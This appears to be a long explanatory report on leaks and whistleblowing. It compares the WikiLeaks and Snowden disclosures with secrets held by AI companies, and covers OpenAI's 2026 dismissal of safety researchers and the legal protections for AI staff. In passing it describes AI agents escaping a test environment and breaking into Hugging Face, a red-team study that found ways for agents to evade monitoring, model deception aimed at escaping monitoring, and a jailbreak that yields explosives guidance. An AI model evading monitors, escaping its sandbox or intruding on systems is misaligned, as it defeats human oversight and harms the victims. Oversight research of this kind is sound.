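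But many people named in the cables came to no harm. Soon after WikiLeaks published all the cables, Associated Press reporters contacted people whom the State Department had marked for strict protection (*AP review finds no WikiLeaks sources threatened*). None feared for their lives, and several did not mind being named. An Italian diplomat said there had been nothing to protect. The reporters called their survey selective and incomplete, and people in the most dangerous countries are probably the hardest to reach and the least likely to speak freely. State Department officials told the reporters that a handful of sources had needed to move, but gave no details.

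The evidence on whether leaks discourage candor is also mixed. A Venezuelan journalist named in a cable predicted that nobody would want to talk to American diplomats any more. Gates called the most dramatic accounts of damage to foreign policy "fairly significantly overwrought", arguing that governments deal with the United States out of self-interest. P. J. Crowley, the former State Department spokesman, told Dishneau that the cables had done no lasting strategic damage but had put individuals' lives and careers at risk.

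### Comparing the redacted and unredacted cables

If redaction prevents harm, the releases before September 2011 should have hurt fewer people than the complete archive did, but at first sight the record suggests they hurt more. The German aide and both ambassadors lost their posts when only a fraction of the cables were public, many of them with names removed. By January 2011, when about 2,700 cables were public, the State Department had already helped a few people move within their own countries and a few others move abroad, according to the Deccan Herald.

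Redacting names could not have protected the ambassadors, though. The US ambassador to Libya was publicly known, so protecting Cretz would have required withholding his remarks about Gaddafi. The early moves do not show that redaction failed either, because the department was mainly worried about cables that had not yet been published. Officials said at the time that they knew of nobody who had been attacked or imprisoned because of the published cables.

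Ashine's case is better evidence that redaction works. The Committee to Protect Journalists read the first 2,000 or so cables and asked WikiLeaks to remove the names of vulnerable journalists, which it promptly did. The committee could not keep up once WikiLeaks began releasing hundreds of thousands of cables. Removing Ashine's name would probably have spared him the interrogation, and readers would still have learned that the government had planned to arrest the editors.

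Comparing the cables available in January 2011 with the full archive can't show how much harm redaction prevented overall, because the archive was both unredacted and more than 90 times larger. Officials also had about nine months to warn people before the complete release. In its 2024 statement on Assange's plea, the U.S. Department of Justice contrasted the newspapers' redacted versions with WikiLeaks' raw files, but did not identify anyone whom the raw files had harmed. The safest conclusion is that removing names protects people who would be hard to identify without them and withholds very little from the public, but doesn't protect people whose own words or conduct are the story.

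### Claims about Snowden that outsiders cannot check

Officials made stronger claims about the harm from Snowden's disclosures, with weaker public evidence. In a December 2013 report, the Defense Intelligence Agency called the scope of the compromised knowledge "staggering" and the damage "grave". The government released a heavily redacted copy of the report but no details to support these words, according to the South China Morning Post's *Pentagon report calls Snowden leak staggering, lacks specifics*. Sanchez (2014), in *The Pentagon report on Snowden's 'grave' threat is gravely overblown*, argued that the harms it described might be largely hypothetical. When the news outlet Vice sued for proof of damage, the agency released pages of completely blacked-out text, according to The Week's *Government releases completely censored pages as 'proof' Snowden damaged national security*.

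Members of Congress saw more, but the House Intelligence Committee conceded in its *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures of Former National Security Agency Contractor* (2016), after a two-year investigation, that the full scope of the damage was unknown and that the intelligence agencies had assessed only a small subset of the documents. The committee still asserted "tremendous damage" in its published highlights. The most specific public example was a Defense Department list of 13 high-risk issues. Several of them would put American troops at greater risk in a future war if Russia or China had the information, but the committee did not say publicly that either country had it. Snowden and other critics rejected the committee's conclusions, according to The Intercept's *Newly Declassified House Intel Report on Snowden Is Rifled With Obvious Falsehoods* (2016).

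The damage may still have been real. If a terrorist group changed how it communicated because of a news story, the agency that noticed might have good reason not to say so. But people who cannot see the evidence shouldn't treat the word "grave" as evidence.

It is also unclear how much of the alleged damage came from publication. The Vindicator's *Snowden leaks still trickling out* reports that Bill Evanina, the top US counterintelligence official, said in 2018 that journalists had released only about 1 percent of what Snowden took. An assessment that covers everything he took may therefore be a poor measure of the effect of what newspapers printed. But copying a large archive is itself risky, because someone may steal the copies that a careful newsroom never publishes.

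### Sorting what AI companies hold

Manning's files were mostly records of what people had done and said. AI companies hold similar records, but they also hold material that is dangerous in itself. The lack of proven deaths after Manning's leaks is therefore reassuring about only some of the companies' secrets.

| Information | What it can prove | What disclosure risks | What redaction can do |
|---|---|---|---|
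| Records of incidents and management decisions | Who knew of a danger, when, and what they decided | Lawsuits, embarrassment, harm to named staff | Remove most of the danger and keep the story |
| Results of dangerous-capability tests | That a model can do something dangerous and the company knew | Criminals learn which model to use and how | Hide the method and the model's answers, but not the finding |
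| Security architecture | That protections were weak or missing | Thieves and spies learn where to look | Reduce the risk, though even a general description may help them |
| Working attack details | That a flaw is real | Immediate attacks on everyone with the same flaw | Very little, because the detail is what makes it dangerous |
| Model weights | Almost nothing about the company's conduct | Permanent loss of control over the model | Nothing |

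Test results are the hardest to judge. LawAI gives the example of a company whose tests show that a model, after a little "jailbreaking" (getting around its safeguards), gives extremely effective guidance on building explosives. The public would need to know the result and what the company did about it, but not how the testers got past the safeguards. Even the bare result could be harmful if the model were already on sale, since criminals would learn which product to try. Disclosing the result before release would be much safer and more useful, because the company could still fix the model.

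Leaked attack tools have a worse record than leaked documents. In March 2017 WikiLeaks announced that it had obtained CIA hacking tools. The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) called this the largest data loss in the agency's history, although WikiLeaks at first published only the tools' names and brief descriptions. A month later, a group called the Shadow Brokers posted working attack code that the National Security Agency (NSA) had developed. In May 2017 criminals used part of it in WannaCry, a program that locked computers in about 150 countries and disrupted hospitals in England. This harm is well documented, and it reached people who had no connection with the NSA. Microsoft had already issued a fix for the flaw that WannaCry exploited, but many organizations had not installed it.

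### The parts of an incident report

Most safety failures at an AI company will leave behind documents that mix several of these kinds of information. Suppose an employee has an internal report about an agent that got out of its test environment and broke into another company's systems. The parts that prove a failure by management are fairly ordinary:

- the dates of each warning, and the roles of the people who received it;
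- the decision to continue the test, and the reasons given for it;
- a general statement of which safeguards were off;
- the date on which the company told the victim.

An attacker would have little use for any of these, but would want details of any unrepaired flaw, the passwords and keys, the network layout, the sequence of commands the agent used, and the level of activity that triggers a monitoring alert.

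The agent's own logs are more difficult because they may be the best evidence of what it did and how long it went unnoticed, but may also contain every step of the attack. A summary would be safer, but readers would have to trust whoever wrote it. An expert could check the summary against the original logs.

The risk also falls once the software's maker has fixed a flaw and its customers have installed the fix. A description of the flaw is then much less useful to an attacker, while the timeline of management's decisions is as informative as before. That gives an employee or a journalist a reason to release the timeline first and the technical evidence later, if at all.

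### The LLaMA weights

Model weights can't be redacted, and the leak of Meta's LLaMA shows that they can't be taken back either. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of this family of language models to approved researchers for noncommercial use. About a week later, someone posted a link to them on the message board 4chan, and copies spread over BitTorrent. Meta asked websites to remove the copies they hosted, but it couldn't delete the ones on people's own computers. Within days, a programmer published software that could run the smallest version on a laptop.

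Two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Meta that June about the danger of fraud, malware and harassment. Nobody has traced a major disaster to the leak, and in July Meta itself released a successor, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download. The case is good evidence that a company can't undo a leak of weights. It helps little in judging how much harm such a leak could do now, because LLaMA was a weak model by today's standards. The weights also would not have helped anyone expose a failure at Meta, because people can use them to test what a model can do but not to find out what managers knew about it.

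### The cost of restricting access

Manning's leaks also led the State Department to share less with other agencies. Manning could read the department's cables because it had put them on a network it shared with the military, partly in response to the intelligence failures before September 11, 2001. The department cut that connection in November 2010. Kennedy (2011), in *Information Sharing in the Era of WikiLeaks*, told the Senate that officials were trying to secure their systems while still sharing information effectively, but in the meantime analysts who had relied on the cables lost a source.

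AI companies have also tightened access. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had adopted a policy of "information tenting", which limited who could know about sensitive projects. While OpenAI was developing its o1 model, staff could discuss the project in shared offices only with colleagues cleared for it. The company also kept some of its technology on computers isolated from other networks and put fingerprint scanners on certain rooms. The newspaper linked the changes to fears of foreign spying and the rise of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, not to whistleblowers. So the companies would probably have restricted access even if no employee had talked to a reporter.

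In 2026, Reuters reported complaints about broad access to OpenAI's code, so these measures evidently left gaps. A spy could exploit that access, but an engineer who can see other teams' projects can also notice when one of them is running a dangerous test.

Companies can avoid much of this conflict by restricting some secrets more than others. Safety researchers need to test a model, and sometimes to study its inner workings, but they seldom need to copy its weights to another computer. A company can therefore guard the weights very tightly without making its staff less able to spot failures. Hiding incident records from its own engineers would reduce that ability much more, and those records are also the least dangerous for outsiders to read once the technical details are removed.

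### Security as a cover for embarrassment

Supporters of wider disclosure reply that organizations cite security to hide things that are merely embarrassing. The Manning assessments offer some evidence for this. According to BuzzFeed News' *Here Are The Never-Before-Seen US Government Damage Reports*, officials noted in several of them that the leaked records contained details of civilian casualties unknown to the public, and warned that the press or adversaries could use these details to weaken support for the wars. Adversaries might well have done so, but citizens who change their minds about a war because they learn how many civilians died in it do not threaten security.

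An AI company would have the same temptation. OpenAI dismissed three researchers in autumn 2026, and Nolan cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of the information at issue concerned the architecture of the company's infrastructure. That information could be details that would help a thief, a diagram that someone needed to understand a safety failure, or both at once. Neither OpenAI nor the researchers have described it publicly, so outsiders cannot tell whether sharing it was dangerous.

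A company's objection to publication is easier to assess when it is specific. If the company asks a newsroom to remove a server's address or the description of an unrepaired flaw, the reason is obvious and the story loses little. If it objects just as strongly to a list of dates and decisions with no technical details, security is unlikely to be its only reason. Even a date can sometimes reveal which monitoring system missed an attack, but the company could explain that in confidence to someone able to check it.

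## Should telling an outside safety organization be protected?

On October 1, 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organization. California law gives an employee who confides in such an organization no more protection than one who talks to a newspaper. The dismissals are a difficult test of that rule because OpenAI had invited outside evaluators in and assigned one of the three researchers to work with them.

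### From the Hugging Face investigation to the dismissals

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and the company afterward let researchers from METR and Redwood Research examine internal records of the attack. Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR. Mikita Balesni also worked on the company's investigation, and Jasmine Wang was a program manager on the safety team, according to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. METR published a detailed report on the incident in late August.

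On September 1, the technology news site The Information published an article about Astra, a new OpenAI model. The model's design reportedly improved its performance but made its reasoning steps harder for people to see. Safety researchers read a model's written reasoning for signs that it is planning something it shouldn't. Korbak, Wang and Balesni had all contributed to a July 2025 paper arguing that this monitoring can help detect risks, though it is imperfect and may not last.

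OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak and began looking for its source, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which summarizes a later Wall Street Journal report. In September the company's security staff called the three researchers into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones and show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The staff suspected them of passing details of model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside AI safety researcher. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026), drawing on the same report, adds that some of the three had set their messages to Greenblatt to disappear. OpenAI considered Signal an unapproved app but said that using it was not the only reason it fired them.

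All three had also posted on X that month, either about safety concerns or in favor of "pacing", which means slowing the development of the most advanced AI so that safety work can catch up. The researchers say Wang coined the term. In July, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies had signed an open letter calling for such a slowdown.

When the dismissals became public on October 1, OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". Bloomberg reported that some of the information concerned OpenAI's infrastructure. Representative Greg Casar wrote that OpenAI appeared to be "firing whistleblowers" and promised to send the company a demand for transparency. California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI the same week. Nolan describes the subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks, so it is not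 evidence that the state was investigating the dismissals.

On October 8 the researchers published a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They denied leaking to The Information and wrote that the dismissals had made their former colleagues "afraid to speak". They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside safety auditors, to keep its models monitorable, and to let its researchers go on talking openly with outside ones. Each of them also gave an account on X:

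| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job; nobody told him what he had done wrong or gave him a reason in writing |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organizations | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
| Wang | Accessing an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, and IT staff had not acted on her request to remove it; when she opened a sensitive email by mistake, she told the executive within minutes |

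OpenAI replied the next day. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes the company's statement that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI called this a significant breach of trust and said the dismissals were unrelated to raising safety concerns.

### What the two sides agree on

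Neither side disputes that OpenAI dismissed the three researchers after an internal investigation, or that contact with outside evaluators was part of the disagreement. They also agree about what OpenAI should do next. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that in an internal memo OpenAI gave to reporters, an unnamed research leader praised the researchers' work and "strongly" agreed with their recommendations.

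Balesni and OpenAI disagree about whether the researchers broke the rules and why OpenAI dismissed them. Balesni called OpenAI's stated reasons a pretext and said the company had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. OpenAI told NPR that all three had violated its policies more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group.

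The public does not know exactly what the information was, or whether it was related to the agent incidents. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) notes that OpenAI did not directly answer when TechCrunch asked which policies the researchers had broken and how the company protects staff who raise safety concerns.

OpenAI may have good reasons for saying so little. Employers seldom discuss individual dismissals, and describing the information might reveal it. The company also had recent cause to worry about spying. According to the Free Press Journal, a Saudi engineer at OpenAI was under arrest a few weeks earlier, accused of bugging a room where executives met. But OpenAI could say which policies it means without revealing secrets, which would let outsiders judge whether the policies were as clear as it says.

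Wang's account would be the easiest to check, because her request to the IT staff and her message to the executive should both have left records. It may be harder to establish what was said in the Signal chats, because messages that have disappeared can't be used to prove a leak or to clear the people accused of one.

### When talking to evaluators is part of the job

Lawyers use the term "duty speech" for what employees say in the course of their work. When a whistleblower's job is to find problems, courts have sometimes treated their warnings as ordinary work that the law does not protect. In *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), the US Supreme Court ruled against a Los Angeles prosecutor who said his superiors had punished him for a memo about a misleading search warrant affidavit. He had written the memo as part of his job, so the First Amendment did not protect him from discipline over it.

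*Garcetti* concerns the free-speech rights of government employees. California has rejected its approach in the state's general whistleblower statute, Section 1102.5, which protects a report to a listed recipient whether or not making it was part of the employee's duties. A safety researcher who warns a manager about a violation of law therefore doesn't lose protection just because finding violations is part of the job.

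Korbak, Wang and Balesni instead rely on their duties to argue that they did not leak. If OpenAI asked them to talk to outsiders, the company had authorized what they said. They wrote that they did not believe they had ever dealt with outsiders "outside the mandates of our jobs". Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable. According to the letter, OpenAI executives and board members supported this work, and he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

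This is a good defense, especially for Korbak, since a technical contact who won't talk is no use to an evaluator. But permission to discuss the Hugging Face breach with METR would not cover every subject, organization or messaging app. The researchers also wrote that the investigation was "without precedent" and that internal policies "were being developed in real time". If the rules that OpenAI accuses Korbak of breaking were still being written, it is hard to see how he could have known the limits. If they were older rules, such as those on approved apps or access to other people's email, the novelty of the investigation is a much weaker excuse.

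Even if OpenAI had authorized everything the three did, the dismissals might still be legal. Most employment in California is "at will", which means an employer can dismiss someone for almost any reason the law does not forbid. OpenAI's permission would help Korbak if the company accused him of misusing trade secrets, but METR would still not be among the recipients listed in the whistleblower statutes.

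The three researchers might have a better claim based on what they said inside OpenAI, where, according to the Journal, they campaigned to keep AI systems visible and open to outside scrutiny. Those statements would be protected only if they concerned a suspected violation of law or a catastrophic risk, not just a poor research decision. If the researchers could show that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the burden of proof would shift to OpenAI.

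### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal in 2024

OpenAI had made a similar accusation in April 2024, when it dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

In *OpenAI #8*, a commentary on events at the company, Zvi Mowshowitz recounts that Aschenbrenner attributed his firing to a security memo, not to the brainstorming document he had shared about six months earlier. The memo was about protecting model weights and important algorithms from spies, particularly Chinese ones. Aschenbrenner sent it to the board after a major security incident, and the human resources department gave him an official warning for doing so. When OpenAI dismissed him, he said, he learned that the memo was "the reason this is a firing and not a warning".

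If OpenAI did give him that explanation, it is unusually direct evidence of retaliation, because employers rarely admit that a warning to the board affected a dismissal. But the account comes from Aschenbrenner alone, and OpenAI's official reason for dismissing him was the leak. None of the three researchers dismissed in 2026 has described a similar admission. Korbak's position also differed because OpenAI had assigned him to work with outsiders, whereas Aschenbrenner was seeking comments on his own document.

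Both disputes show how an outside disclosure can weaken an employee's position inside the company. An employer that resents someone's warnings to the board may not be allowed to punish them for those warnings, but it can punish them for sending a document to an outside researcher. Safety staff are especially exposed because they collaborate so much with people outside the company. Such a punishment isn't necessarily a pretext, since a company also needs to be able to act when someone gives away its designs.

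### Should the law cover these disclosures?

Before the dismissed researchers had given their side, Charlie Bullock of LawAI wrote that he knew of no law protecting disclosures to outside safety organizations, and that he thought there probably shouldn't be such protection. He added that this did not make the dismissals right, and that he would withhold judgment until more facts came out.

LawAI's earlier warning about trade secrets helps explain this view. If the law protected disclosures to any private group concerned with safety, someone would have to decide which groups qualify. Anyone can found a safety organization, and a competitor could fund one. Even a reputable evaluator might work for several developers and carelessly reveal one company's methods to another. The attorney general's office does not compete with AI companies or test models for them.

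Bullock was writing about whistleblowers in California, and other laws allow disclosures to a wider range of recipients. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act has no list of permitted recipients, and British law could protect a Google DeepMind researcher in London who told an evaluator about a danger to people's safety after warning the company without success. Telling an expert organization that keeps secrets would also be easier to defend before a British tribunal than telling a newspaper. Legislators who want to protect such disclosures could use these laws as models.

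In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Turner, Scorah and Koch (2026) argue that the dismissals show the danger of letting companies control what evaluators learn. Alex Turner is the former Google DeepMind researcher who tried to stop the company's Pentagon deal. Amber Scorah and Karl Koch each run a group that supports whistleblowers, so they have both experience with the subject and a professional interest in it.

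The three commentators base their case largely on the order of events. On September 12, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called giving evaluators "employee-like access" a great idea. About two weeks later, the company's president, Greg Brockman, signed a White House accord in which AI developers promised to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. President Trump called the accord "morally binding". Two days after the signing, OpenAI dismissed the three researchers. The commentators argue that under voluntary rules, a company "shares only what it wants and hides the rest".

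They also point out that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said he wanted to prevent a race toward models that people cannot monitor. Two days later, the company released GPT-6 Astra, which it says is harder to monitor. This is a good reason not to rely on a company's general assurances, but it doesn't show that the three researchers followed the rules or that Astra's release was related to their dismissal.

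The argument supports independent oversight more convincingly than it supports protecting private disclosures. The government could require companies to admit auditors, or give regulators the staff to do the audits themselves, without letting employees choose which private organization to tell. But any auditor would still depend on what employees were willing to say. METR and Redwood Research had six days to look into the Hugging Face breach and called their investigation brief. In that time, evaluators can miss a problem if nobody tells them which records to ask for.

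A narrow law could meet much of Bullock's concern by protecting employees who report a safety problem to an evaluator that already has a contract with the company and a duty to keep its secrets. Because the company would have chosen the evaluator, a competitor couldn't set up a fake safety group to collect the company's designs. But the company could then avoid hiring the most critical evaluators. Legislators could instead let a public office approve the organizations, which would make them more independent of the company but would require officials able to judge them.

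### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Within weeks of the dismissals, Anthropic and OpenAI both announced arrangements that let evaluators work inside the companies with their permission. Anthropic described its agreement with METR in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), and OpenAI described agreements with four organizations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
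|---|---|---|
| Announced | October 15, 2026 | Mid-November 2026 |
| Assessors | Six members of METR's staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each organization |
| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports | The assessors publish independently |
| Company's control over the text | Can require narrow redactions | Can redact confidential information and request delays |

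The table describes Anthropic's most open arrangement. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI has given access to a wider range of organizations, including Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models. But six people who can follow a problem from one team to another may learn more than a larger group confined to agreed topics.

Redaction could matter even more than access. Almost everything an assessor sees at an AI company is confidential, including the date of an ignored warning. Readers would still learn how OpenAI's managers had behaved if the company redacted only technical secrets, but little might remain if it redacted everything confidential. Because Anthropic is limited to narrow redactions, METR has a better basis for objecting to cuts. OpenAI can request a delay but not require one, though an assessor that wants to be invited back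 may find it hard to refuse. A delay of a few weeks would not harm a report on past mistakes, but it could make a warning about a planned release useless.

Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners that banking regulators place inside large banks. METR's staff have similar daily access but not the same authority. They are there because Anthropic agreed to it, whereas a bank can't send examiners away when it dislikes their findings, and the regulator can order the bank to change.

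A test at OpenAI shows what evaluators can achieve without such powers. From July 21 to August 11, researchers from METR and Redwood Research examined the system OpenAI used to monitor its own agents. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026), METR reported several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. It also found that, when the test began, OpenAI had not been monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn by trial and error. The public learned this in October, about ten weeks after the test ended. OpenAI told METR that it had fixed the weaknesses affecting the systems then in use, but METR had not evaluated that claim, as EconoTimes notes.

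Korbak, Wang and Balesni had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to justify ending or greatly restricting its work with METR. OpenAI did not end the relationship, since METR is one of the four assessors. It is harder to tell from outside whether the agreed scope is wide enough to detect another incident like the Hugging Face one early.

### Going to an assessor uninvited

Suppose an engineer at one of these companies sees agents behaving strangely and wants to tell an assessor who has never asked about them. The company's agreement with the assessor might allow the assessor to receive this information even if the company's policies or the engineer's contract bar the engineer from volunteering it. If Korbak's account is right, even an employee whose job is to talk to an evaluator can lose that job over how he did it, and an engineer with no such assignment would be in a weaker position.

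California's whistleblower statutes would probably not protect an engineer who reports a problem to an outside assessor. They cover reports to certain colleagues with authority to investigate or correct the problem, and an assessor with "employee-like access" is still not the company's employee. The federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets does not cover disclosures to private evaluators either. An assessor's promise to keep the engineer's name secret would offer some practical protection.

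The engineer could also report the same facts to a manager with authority to act, or to the attorney general. That report could be protected if it met the other conditions of California law, and the engineer could cite it if the company retaliated. The company could still say that it was punishing the engineer only for talking to the assessor, but it would have to prove this.

Companies could remove much of this risk without a new law. Employment contracts could let staff take any safety concern to an embedded assessor, specify which technical details need separate permission, and forbid the company from punishing anyone who follows those rules. OpenAI has said it agrees with the researchers' call for open dialogue with outside safety groups. If it put that commitment in writing, its remaining staff would know how far they can rely on it.

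## Which routes AI company staff can use today

Until companies put such commitments into contracts, their staff have to rely on laws that treat similar people very differently. Six hypothetical cases show that a person's legal position depends heavily on their job, contract and country, and on whether the danger breaks a law. This section describes the law as of early December 2026. It is not legal advice, and a small change in the facts could change how the law applies.

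| Person | Protected recipients | Protection and remedy | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. California safety researcher who believes the company missed the 15-day reporting deadline | Managers; colleagues with authority to investigate; the attorney general; the Office of Emergency Services | Both California statutes: damages, attorney's fees, a temporary court order and a penalty of up to $10,000 | Anything the researcher tells evaluators or the press; a belief that a court finds unreasonable |
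| 2. California engineer outside the safety team who sees a lawful danger | None for certain; possibly Congress or an inspector general if the company is a federal contractor | Mostly the company's own promises | The job, even if the engineer tells only a manager |
| 3. Contractor or evaluator in California with a non-disclosure agreement | Officials and lawyers, in confidence, about a suspected violation | Federal immunity from trade-secret claims | The contract; a lawsuit for breach of the agreement |
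| 4a. Researcher on an EU-law contract | The company; authorities; the public under conditions | The employer must disprove retaliation; reinstatement and back pay | Many lawful dangers; possibly risks from internal use of a model |
| 4b. Researcher on a UK contract | The employer; a lawyer; listed regulators; others under conditions | Tribunal claim, with no cap on compensation for dismissal | Wider disclosures that a tribunal finds unreasonable |
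| 5. California employee with a work visa and unvested equity | The same as for the employee's job and concern | The same, but a quick court order matters more | Immigration status and shares while the case continues |
| 6. Employee on classified defense work | Inspectors general and Congress, through secure channels; authorized officials | Inspector general review; sometimes a federal lawsuit | Prosecution for telling anyone without authorization |

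### A missed reporting deadline

If the company had to report an incident within 15 days and didn't, it broke SB 53. The researcher can then tell a manager, the attorney general or the Office of Emergency Services, and needs only reasonable cause to believe the company broke the law.

However, many serious incidents fall outside the reporting duty. The state said even the Hugging Face breach did not meet SB 53's threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). A researcher who reported a similar break-in might struggle to show reasonable cause. Evidence that a model had deceived the company to escape monitoring would help, because the company may have to report such deception even if nobody gets hurt.

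The researcher may also not know whether the company filed a report. The Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymized summaries, starting by January 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. LawAI points out that companies have a reason to tell staff when they report an incident, to avoid needless calls to the attorney general. The researcher may therefore be able to find out by asking a manager.

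An incident below the threshold can still lead to an investigation. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) reports that the attorney general opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident in August. In November he sued OpenAI, accusing it of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could put the public at risk, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

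Staff can also report other breaches of SB 53. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes a complaint by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to, including on loss of control. If the group is right, an OpenAI employee in California who knew why the assessments were missing could tell the attorney general, regardless of their job.

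### A lawful danger outside the safety team

The engineer has much weaker protection. SB 53 protects the engineer only if they are a covered employee and the danger is catastrophic. If either condition fails and no law has been broken, California's two statutes do not protect the engineer even for raising the danger with their own manager.

The way a company notifies employees of their rights may help them work out whether they are covered. Section 1107.1, as FindLaw reproduces it, lets a frontier developer inform covered employees of their rights by posting a notice at work or by writing to each of them once a year. An engineer who receives a personal notice has some evidence that the company considers them covered, but a poster is little evidence because everyone in the office can see it.

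Other state laws are unlikely to fill the gap. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) notes that 44 states let employees challenge dismissals that violate public policy, but that courts have required those employees to identify a specific statutory violation.

Kodama and Chen explain that large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, normally every three months. If the company assessed this risk but sent no summary, the engineer would have a violation to report.

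The attorney general's lawsuit could eventually help too. California's nuisance statutes cover activities that harm the health of a considerable number of people. If a court agrees that developing a dangerous model can be a public nuisance, some dangerous conduct that now looks lawful would violate a state statute, and section 1102.5 would protect reports of it. Until then, the engineer would be relying on an untested argument.

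### Contractors and outside evaluators

California's statutes prohibit employers from punishing employees, but they don't prohibit an AI company from ending its agreement with a contractor or an evaluation organization, even one that finds the company has misrepresented its test results. LawAI suggests that someone who works full-time for one company on a long contract could argue that they are legally an employee. A specialist who tests a model for three weeks could hardly make that argument.

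The federal trade-secrets immunity is more useful to the contractor because it protects any individual, not just employees. But it covers only trade-secret claims, so the company might still sue for breach of the non-disclosure agreement. A court might refuse to enforce the agreement against a report to the authorities, but the contractor would first have to pay for a defense.

Securities law offers more protection if the company also misled its investors, because the SEC forbids anyone from using a confidentiality agreement to impede a report to the agency. Neither rule requires the company to take the contractor back. If the danger breaks no law, a contractor in California may have no protection, while one in New York may qualify under that state's broader statute.

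### EU and UK contracts

Suppose a researcher in Paris and one at Google DeepMind in London discover that a model lacks the security that the EU's AI Act requires. The Paris researcher can tell the company, a national authority or the EU's AI Office, and can go public if doing so meets the conditions in French law. Koivula and Koch write that people outside the EU, such as the London researcher, can also qualify for protection if they have an EU employment contract, whatever their citizenship. The protection also covers colleagues and relatives who might suffer retaliation.

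The London researcher can tell Google DeepMind about the same breach, because British law also covers breaches of foreign legal duties. Telling the AI Office is riskier because it is not on the British government's list of prescribed persons, so the researcher would have to meet the stricter conditions for a wider disclosure. Members of Parliament are on the list, but only for matters that one of the listed regulators handles.

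If the danger breaks no law, the London researcher is usually better off, because British law protects reports of danger to anyone's health or safety. In the EU, protection depends more on the country. The appendix to OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) notes that Irish law also covers actions that endanger health or safety, but Koivula and Koch found that Ireland had not yet designated anyone to receive reports about AI.

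A British tribunal can award unlimited compensation to someone dismissed for whistleblowing. If they apply within seven days of losing the job, it can also order the employer to keep paying them until the hearing. Remedies under the EU rules include reinstatement and full back pay, though national courts apply them differently.

### A visa and unvested equity

An employee on an H-1B visa, which many foreign engineers in the United States hold, may have to leave the country before a court rules on a retaliation claim, even if the claim eventually succeeds. After losing a job, an H-1B worker generally has up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change status or leave. Ganz and Koch warn that this deadline may make it hard to bring a claim or defend it in court.

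A temporary court order could keep the person employed, and LawAI notes that employees outside the safety team can seek one too if they have reported a violation of SB 53. But the court would have to act within weeks, and section 1107.1 lets the company discipline an employee for unrelated conduct even while an order is in force. The two sides would probably disagree about whether the conduct was unrelated.

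Employees who report safety failures also risk losing unvested equity. According to self-reported figures that Ganz and Koch cite, median pay for engineers at Anthropic is about $557,000 a year, of which 44 to 57 percent is equity. An engineer at the median could lose about $245,000 to $317,000 in equity for each year out of work. Ganz and Koch think courts would probably let a successful plaintiff recover lost equity, but few statutes explicitly provide for this, and the employee would have to go without it in the meantime.

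Retaliation can also affect a whistleblower's spouse who works in the industry. LawAI points out that spouses in the San Francisco Bay Area often both work in AI and that SB 53 does not protect family members.

### Classified defense work

An employee on a classified project may know about a danger that even their own lawyer is not allowed to hear about in detail. SB 53 gives such employees little help because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government. Their main protection is a federal law on defense contractors, section 4701 of Title 10 of the US Code.

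That law protects contractors' employees who report violations of law related to a defense contract, gross mismanagement of one, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. They can tell an inspector general, a member of Congress, a Defense Department official who oversees the contract, or a company manager responsible for investigating misconduct. An employee who suffers retaliation first complains to the department's inspector general, and can generally sue in federal court if the department denies relief or takes more than 210 days. But the law does not authorize anyone to pass classified details to a person who lacks the right clearance or a need to know them. In practice, the employee has to ask the inspector general's office or the congressional committee how to deliver the information securely.

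Work for intelligence agencies falls outside section 4701. The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 lets agency employees and contractors take an "urgent concern" to Congress in these steps:

1. The employee reports to the inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether the complaint appears credible.
2. If it does, the inspector general sends it to the head of the agency, who has seven days to forward it to the congressional intelligence committees.
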